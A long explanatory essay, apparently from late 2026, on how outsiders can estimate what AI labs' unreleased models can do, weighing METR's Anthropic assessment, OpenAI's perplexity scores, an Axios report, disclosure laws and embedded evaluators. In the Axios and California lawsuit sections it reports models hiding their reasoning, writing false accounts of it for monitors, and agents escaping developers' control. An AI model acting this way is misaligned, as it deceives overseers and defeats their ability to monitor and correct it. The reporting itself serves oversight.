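The main precedent was Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic had planned but not released. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that it performed better than its predecessor, but not by enough to justify its cost. A month later, the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that the model had performed well and that Anthropic had used it to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The theory combined the two reports, although they differed on how good the model was.

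Another clue was that GPT-4o was better than GPT-4 despite apparently being much smaller. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, had estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, against about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. This would make sense if GPT-4o had been trained on the outputs of a larger hidden model. But OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and a strong incentive to make its models cheaper to run, and it could have done this with better data and longer training. Smaller, better models were likely whether or not GPT-5 existed, so they were weak evidence for it.

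Later evidence supports only a small part of the theory. OpenAI did have a large unreleased model, codenamed Orion, which came out as GPT-4.5 that February. It was expensive to run, and many users found the improvement modest. Altman described GPT-5 at the time as a future system that would combine OpenAI's reasoning models with its ordinary ones. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about seven months after the theory appeared. There is still no good evidence that a finished GPT-5 existed in January. OpenAI's strongest known unreleased model that month was probably o3, which it had already announced.

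The precedent also became weaker later in January 2025, when Amodei denied that Anthropic had used a larger or more expensive model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it isn't clear whether he meant both versions. The theory's author had written that it felt compelling "because it makes sense", but several explanations that didn't require a hidden GPT-5 would have made commercial sense too.

### Rumours, hype and deliberate leaks

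Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 16. Starting from odds of 1 to 3, they give odds of 16 to 3, or a probability of about 84%. If the second report merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 57%, where the first report left it. In an intermediate case, two reporters may have different sources who both heard the same claim at one staff meeting. The second report then shows that the first reporter didn't invent the claim, but it isn't a second observation of the model. If its likelihood ratio is 1.25 once the first report is known, the probability rises only to about 63%.

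Coverage of OpenAI's manuscripts shows how easily several reports can share one source. Infobae, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* all reported the withdrawals. All three relied at least partly on Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, so reading them all gave little more evidence than reading Retraction Watch alone. The dozens of people who compiled Alpöge's proof were much closer to independent, because each ran the code.

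Hype lowers the likelihood ratio of an announcement by making claims more common when there is no breakthrough. Suppose a careful company announces a breakthrough 40% of the time when it has one and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of its announcement is 8. If a company prone to hype announces one 80% of the time when it has one and 40% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio is only 2.

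OpenAI had a false alarm of this kind in October 2025. Kevin Weil, a manager there, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who ran the website listing them replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Finding them was useful, but it wasn't evidence that the model could solve open problems.

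A deliberate leak has a similar weakness, because the leaker chooses what outsiders see. A company that wants to impress investors can hint at its best test score and omit the rest. Even an honest employee may leak only the results that seem exciting. Altman's post about gpt2-chatbot encouraged people to connect the model with OpenAI, but he could have written it to attract attention whether the model was a major or minor advance.

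Outsiders don't have to trust a company's motives as much when it publishes something they can check. Weil's post gave readers reason to trust GPT-5 only if they already trusted OpenAI. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a Lean checker on Alpöge's proof, and a false proof would almost certainly fail, whatever its author's motives.

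## What insiders and outside assessors have disclosed about unreleased models

In November 2026, outsiders got three unusually direct accounts of unreleased models. METR reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, OpenAI published previously private test scores, and more than two dozen people spoke to a reporter at the news site Axios. All three accounts describe models better than those on sale, but only the first two include numbers.

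### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from the company's own use of AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic provided. METR saw test scores for internal models, sample tasks and answers, and records of how efficiently the company had trained its models over the years. It also saw how much computing power went into different kinds of training, how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents, how much code its staff produced, and which employees it credited with particular advances. Anthropic also shared forecasts of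 how a future model would score.

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews kept to predefined topics and left out particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant data. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believed they knew as much as anyone at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. METR probably could not have made sense of so much material in eleven weeks without their help, but it therefore relied partly on Anthropic to interpret Anthropic's records.

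The Indian Express lists four unreleased models by the codenames that Anthropic gave METR. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The other, Unreleased 2022, dates from 2022, so Anthropic has withheld it for about four years, though a model that old can't be near the current frontier.

### Why the unreleased models raised the estimate

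Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Across that interval, a year of progress at the new rate equals between 18 months and almost three years at the earlier one.

Based on everything they had seen, METR's staff think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team did not fully agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

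Anthropic had already published lower estimates. According to Mowshowitz, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from about six weeks earlier, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year. In the nine months after the pace changes, its public models improve by 13 points, a rate of about 17 a year, or 1.7 times the old rate. Three months later, the company finishes a private model that scores 19 points above the starting level, so the rate over the full year is 19, or 1.9 times the old rate. The last three months alone added 6 points, a rate of 24 a year, which nobody outside the company could have seen. In a real estimate, analysts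 fit a line through all the models' scores, but the newest models still strongly affect its slope.

The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, since both numbers lie well inside METR's interval. The unreleased models matter more because they help rule out the possibility that Anthropic's public scores reflect a single jump when it built Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz never believed this, but he accepts that someone who looked only at public models could defend it. He thinks the scores of the newer internal models rule it out.

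A mixture of the two explanations is also possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with Claude's help and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data quite well. If some of the recent progress was a one-time jump, anyone who extends the 1.9 rate into next year will overestimate that year's models.

The same chart suggests that some unreleased models are close in capability to public ones. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on it as two public models, and the scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pre-training run. If dprkay is right, the July model that Anthropic had still not released in November had a long release lag but a very small capability gap,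 because customers already had a model from the same run. Model 4 is a better candidate for a large gap. dprkay assumes it belongs to the large Mythos class, partly because it scored so well.

### What the 1.9 might get wrong

METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for this ratio, may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, recent progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast as normal. The ratio also covers a single company, so the frontier as a whole may have accelerated less.

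The AECI favours tasks with answers that a computer or examiner can verify, which may make progress look faster than it is on vaguer work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues more broadly that AI does much worse on messy work at real companies than on benchmarks. Using OpenAI's data on research tasks, he finds that the length of task its AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released equally detailed data, so it doesn't test METR's estimate directly. It is still a good reason not to assume that AI improving twice as fast on benchmarks is also becoming useful twice as fast.

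METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates appeared to have risen again recently, AI may take over more of the research, and AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from increasing its training compute faster than before. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though METR calls that number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and makes few contributions on its own.

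Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because individual productivity is not the same as company productivity. In May, it had similarly criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

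The 12 and the 1.9 could both be roughly right. Suppose half the time between one model and the next goes to writing code and analysing results, and half to waiting for experiments to finish running on chips. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the second, the whole process takes 54% as long as before, so development is only about 1.8 times as fast. An outsider who heard the poll results from a friend at Anthropic and assumed that the company's progress had sped up 12-fold would have overestimated the speedup by a factor of about six.

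### What readers have to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, for the commercial and safety reasons McCandlish gave. The public version omits the detailed list of data and the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. It kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material.

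Outsiders can check the part of the chart that leads to 1.7 by testing Anthropic's released models, but they can't check the scores of Models 2, 3 and 4, which raise the figure to 1.9, until Anthropic releases those models. They also have to take METR's word for the 80% estimate and for its finding that no major obstacle is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about the obstacles, because its understanding of them changed several times as it received more information. It accepts that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

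There are reasons to think that judgement was honest. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. It does have a reason not to offend AI companies, since they give it access to their models and usage credit, as NDTV notes. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and people are less likely to convince themselves of a result that surprises them.

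Anthropic's incentives were mixed. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, so a report that his company had doubled its speed was also embarrassing. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement adds little evidence, since METR drew those conclusions largely from his company's data.

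Two weeks later METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study that requires much less trust because other researchers can test the same public models. It found that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Tests of public models can't include the models that raised the Anthropic estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

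### OpenAI's log-perplexity scores

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measurement that AI companies normally treat as a trade secret. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he plotted how well the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict the next token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) in text they have not seen. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of training.

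The score is the *log-perplexity*. For each token, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Over *n* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose a test has only two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 80% and the second 20%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22 and 1.61, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.92. A better model that gives the tokens 90% and 25% scores about 0.75. A model that gave every token in the test a probability of 100% would score zero.

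The table's third column converts each published score into the probability a model would give each correct token if that probability were the same for every token. The conversion is correct only if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
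| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model used on open maths problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions |
| A range OpenAI expects to reach | 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Unknown |

The last two rows come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The increase from 37% to 47% compounds with every token, so over ten average tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the correct sequence about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

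Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year when it upgraded the model at about 0.76. Solutions then began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. The upgraded model may be the one behind the 722 manuscripts.

The chart also includes OpenAI's next internal model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI has a model that predicts the test code better than GPT-6.2 does, which is much stronger evidence than a rumour of a better model.

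They don't know what that model can do. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for the ones that will appear between 0.68 and 0.7. The score also describes a model after pre-training, when much of the work may still remain, as it did for GPT-4.

### The limits of perplexity

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4 on this chart. Someone who saw only the chart would think OpenAI had made no progress for almost three years. In that time, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5, mostly by improving what happens after pre-training. Pachocki concedes the point. Reasoning in written steps greatly increases what a model can do but does not improve its log-perplexity, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. The chart therefore omits gains from post-training, which can be large even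 when its line is flat.

A lower score also doesn't guarantee better results on a particular task. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests and found that each step in turning a model's raw probabilities into its final mark weakens the relationship between them. For example, if a model raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40% but raises that of a wrong answer from 20% to 45%, it gets the question wrong even though it predicts the right answer better than before.

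Comparisons between companies are even harder because developers train on different data, test on different text and divide text into tokens differently. The division into tokens can change the score even if the predictions are equally good. Suppose two systems' negative log-probabilities for a passage both add up to 90. The system that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.9, while the one that divides it into 90 longer tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0. Microsoft's AI chief made the general objection that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

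This may also affect comparisons among OpenAI's own models, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this change. If the new method produces fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, the newer models look worse than they are, and the change accounts for some of the flat stretch after GPT-4.

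The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this worry, mostly doesn't share it, but he grants that it's possible because OpenAI admits it held back only a small amount of test data. A small test can be unrepresentative, and if similar code got into the training data of recent models, their scores would improve without any gain in general ability.

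Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either, though it must be above zero because some code is impossible to predict. A model that goes from 0.8 to 0.7 has eliminated half of its avoidable error if the lowest achievable score is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. Equal drops on the chart can therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

OpenAI's chart supports METR's finding that AI development has sped up, but accounts of the cause differ. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes its steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Both could be true, since they concern different companies and measures, but it would be unwise to apply METR's 80% figure to OpenAI.

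Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors judge where OpenAI stands, but said the need for shared safety measures mattered more. He wants companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can monitor AI better. OpenAI deserves some credit for candour in publishing data that is useful to its competitors, though it also chose a measure on which its latest models look very good.

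Anthropic may have withheld equivalent scores for its own models. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, strongly suspects that the unredacted METR report contains them, although he has no private information. METR did say it had seen data on the strength of Anthropic's pre-training.

### What insiders told Axios

Two days after OpenAI's post, Mills reported in Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they have released. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say that many employees no longer believe the newest models can be released safely, and that recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research have shocked the researchers themselves.

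The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Employees were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones, while others thought researchers could fix the problem. Mills also reports that no internal model has yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, which limits what "far more powerful" can mean.

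An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly, and that it had delayed pre-training on a recent model to improve security. The replies make the safety concerns more credible, but neither gives the size of the gap.

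The article's claim about capability is its weakest part, because "far more powerful" has no defined scale. One employee might use it for a model that solves famous mathematics problems, and another for one that is a few months ahead at programming. The article's examples (the Riemann proof, OpenAI's mathematics and the Hugging Face attack) were already public. An outsider who knew about them should raise the probability of a large gap only a little after reading the article.

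Mills's two dozen sources are better evidence of a serious dispute inside the companies than of what the models can do. People can report directly on an argument they took part in, but only some of them will have used the models. Mills spoke to people inside and outside the two companies, so some may have heard about the models only from colleagues.

The number of sources also doesn't show how common their view is. If the two companies had 5,000 employees in total (an invented number) and only 2% were this alarmed, there would still be 100 for a reporter to find. Alarmed employees have more reason to contact a journalist than contented ones.

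### Comparing the evidence

| | METR on Anthropic | OpenAI's perplexity scores | Axios's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews, with some material withheld | The developer's own measurements | Varies by person, from direct experience to hearsay |
| Main incentives | To be accurate, but also to keep its access | To support common limits, and to look strong | To warn the public, settle arguments or, for shareholders, talk up the company |
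| What outsiders can check | Scores of released models | Little, because OpenAI controls the test text | Very little, because most sources are anonymous |
| Date of the information | To 29 October 2026 | Published 22 November 2026 | Published 24 November 2026 |

METR's assessment is the best of the three for judging the pace of progress, because it combines internal data with an assessor the developer doesn't employ. OpenAI's chart is newer and more precise but narrower. The Axios report is the most recent and the hardest to turn into an estimate, but it covers the fears of people close to the models, which scores don't measure.

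Insiders' reports of what they saw deserve more weight than their interpretations of it. If an engineer says that a model finished a particular task on Tuesday, colleagues could contradict the claim. The same engineer's view that the model will transform science is closer to a forecast, and access to the model may not make that forecast much better than an informed outsider's. The Slack polls show that even honest people can misjudge how much a system they use every day is helping them.

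Another way to judge a claim is to ask whether the speaker would have made it even if it were false. Employees with shares in an AI company benefit when people believe its models are extraordinary, and so do executives who warn that those models are dangerous. A claim is more persuasive when making it could hurt the speaker. An employee who tells a reporter that executives are ignoring safety risks could lose their job, though taking that risk is better evidence that the employee is sincere than that they are right.

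Another advantage of named and numerical claims is that tests can contradict them. If Anthropic releases Model 4 and independent testers score it much lower than METR's chart does, readers will have a reason to distrust the chart. Almost no test result could disprove an anonymous statement that a model is far more powerful, so the source risks little by exaggerating.

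## What laws and commitments require developers to report about internal models

California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require developers to report some information about their unreleased models. But most of the reports go to officials who keep them confidential, and they cover risks rather than test scores, so outsiders still rely on leaks and indirect signs to estimate capabilities.

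| Law | Status in November 2026 | What developers report about internal models | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Summaries of risks from internal use, in confidence; critical safety incidents | Usually every three months; 15 days for incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but not yet in force | Much the same | Every three months; 72 hours for incidents |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | A general account of safety procedures; serious incidents; possibly a detailed report on each model | Depends on the event |

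### California's SB 53

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers of these models, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must report on internal use.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders, even a few selected customers, unless those outsiders are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. Using the model internally does not require a report. If Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra both exceeded the computing threshold, Anthropic had to publish a report on Mythos once it offered the model to companies that maintain important software, but OpenAI did not have to publish one on GPT-6.1 while it kept the model in-house.

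California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through an AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Only staff who need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

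Even the state may not learn about a model before the public does. A developer that started using a model internally the day after sending a quarterly summary could wait three months to report it. Anthropic published the system card with Mythos's test results 42 days after internal use began, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived later.

The August 2025 draft of the bill would have required more public disclosure. It had a provision headed "Internal use assessment publication", according to an outline by Stanford Law School (2025). Amendments removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

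Incident reports arrive sooner but cover less than their name suggests. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. No injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face, so it isn't obvious that the law required OpenAI to report it. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised information about incidents each year, which might show a trend but won't identify a model.

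The campaign group ARI's briefing *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement of SB 53 would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

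California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* shows how hard it can be to get information from a developer, even with subpoenas. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep working with his office. Reporting laws also can't make a company disclose an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI says it learned about the attack from Hugging Face.

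Bonta also claims that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. Like the similar claim in Axios, this one is not quantified, and it is one side's allegation in a lawsuit. But the case could eventually force OpenAI to produce internal documents with dates and scores.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes its provisions on internal use as nearly identical to California's. The act gives developers less time to report incidents than California's law does, but it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also lacks California's protections for whistleblowers.

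New York's main addition is a register of large developers. They must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. Officials will learn from the register which companies to watch, but not which internal models those companies have or how capable the models are.

### Does the EU AI Act reach unreleased models?

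Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give regulators a detailed report, including test results, when they place a model on the market, and must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a high-level account of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of any serious incidents. How much regulators learn about an unreleased model therefore depends largely on whether it can legally count as being on the market.

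Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question. The main argument that such a model can be covered goes as follows:

1. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU, and its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use".
2. A model that staff use for real work is normally part of a system, because engineers have connected it to tools and company data.
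3. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, says that when a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.

A developer could claim either of two exemptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, and a company might argue that a model its researchers use to build the next one is still in development. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that Article 2(8) covers only what happens before any deployment, including internal deployment, and that speeding up the development of commercial models isn't purely scientific research.

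Recital 97 also helps their side less than the third step suggests. It adds that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it then says that models posing systemic risk, which include the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. Both sides can cite it, and a recital only guides the interpretation of the Act's binding articles.

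Where a model is used also matters. A model that runs in California for staff in California may not be in service in the EU, although Pistillo considers whether the Act could apply because people in the EU use its output. The argument for coverage is stronger if a company's European office uses the model every day. Kwon and Casper favour broad coverage, but they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's work, so their view isn't independent support for his arguments. Until a court or regulator settles the question, the lack of an EU report on a model is almost no evidence that the model doesn't exist.

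### Three ways to escape notice

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws: unclear scope, assessments that go out of date, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them. Three hypothetical models illustrate these gaps.

California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" in-house, but neither state defines the word. If 40 researchers at a company use a model to design its successor, the company could decide that this isn't extensive use and that the model is still an experiment, and so skip the review.

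Suppose a model called Wren passes a full assessment in January, and its developer then updates it every week, adding half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time. The company's policy requires a new assessment after any single update that adds two points. After 12 weeks, Wren has gained six points, about three-quarters of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, without triggering a new assessment. The next quarterly summary can still describe the model as it was in January.

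Swift belongs to a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has no sales. Swift exceeds California's computing threshold, but the start-up's revenue is too low for it to owe quarterly summaries or appear on New York's register. The start-up also owes no transparency report, because it has never offered Swift to anyone. Unless Swift causes a reportable incident, officials will probably learn about it only if someone discloses it. AIREA, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand developers' code, training data and model weights, but officials would first need to know which company to ask.

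Wren's case is probably the most important for estimating the internal frontier today. The leading companies have far more than $500 million in revenue, so regulators know who they are, but officials lack recent information about models that are improving quickly. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could instead require an assessment when a model reaches a certain capability, or when a company has used a certain amount of computing power to run it. The second rule would be harder to evade, though heavy use doesn't always mean high risk.

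### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, investigate and publish.

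The main reason to put evaluators inside a company is to let them examine models long before release. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished version shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

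Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR's redacted report on the company's pace of development followed three weeks later. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

Accenture is the more questionable choice. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Such business gives an evaluator more reason to accept a redaction, because a dispute could put that business at risk.

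OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work differs a lot:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It also plans to test the company's monitoring.
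- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of these projects is mainly about capability. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo's access includes some unreleased models, so Apollo's reports could at least show that a model existed by a certain date. Outsiders would learn much more if assessors also published when internal use began and how the model scored on a standard test.

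OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused and how this limits the conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise.

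Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

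These restrictions matter for estimating hidden capability because an assessor can't ask for a model's scores without knowing the model exists. People at OpenAI mention new models to each other casually, and an assessor who can't hear those conversations depends on the company to say which models are relevant.

### Should developers publish their best internal scores?

In the AI Futures Project essay on secret AGI, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that a company should commit to publishing its best internal results on all important capability measures once its models reach a certain score on agreed benchmarks. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. The company would publish its argument that these models are safe, and its employees could criticise that argument in public without asking permission.

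If companies regularly published scores for their internal models, outsiders could measure the capability gap directly instead of estimating it from past delays in announcing models. With monthly updates, the public would usually be no more than a month behind what a company had measured. A company could still hide an ability by not testing for it, or delay all reporting by not running the benchmarks that trigger it.

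One objection is that disclosing high scores would help rivals and make them race harder. Kokotajlo used to think, similarly, that openness would cause an intense race, and that whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power would win.

He now thinks the race is happening anyway and rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not a company announces its progress. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project, so secrecy would mainly keep the information from the American public. A company can publish scores and safety arguments without giving away the model. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but thinks the extra scrutiny would be worth it.

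His argument about spying is stronger than his claim that companies are already going as fast as they can. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace, and OpenAI has shelved a model. A company that can choose to slow down can change its mind when it sees a rival's scores. Competitors also learn from a high score that a difficult goal is achievable, even if they don't learn how. But companies that want to slow down together need a way to check that nobody is secretly pulling ahead, and published scores would help with that.

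Giving ten thousand researchers access to the models is riskier than publishing scores, because some researchers could distil the models and monitoring might not catch everyone who did. OpenAI has already published its log-perplexity scores, but it chose the measure and the date. Kokotajlo's proposal would take both choices away from the company.

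## Turning a delay into a capability estimate, and testing it

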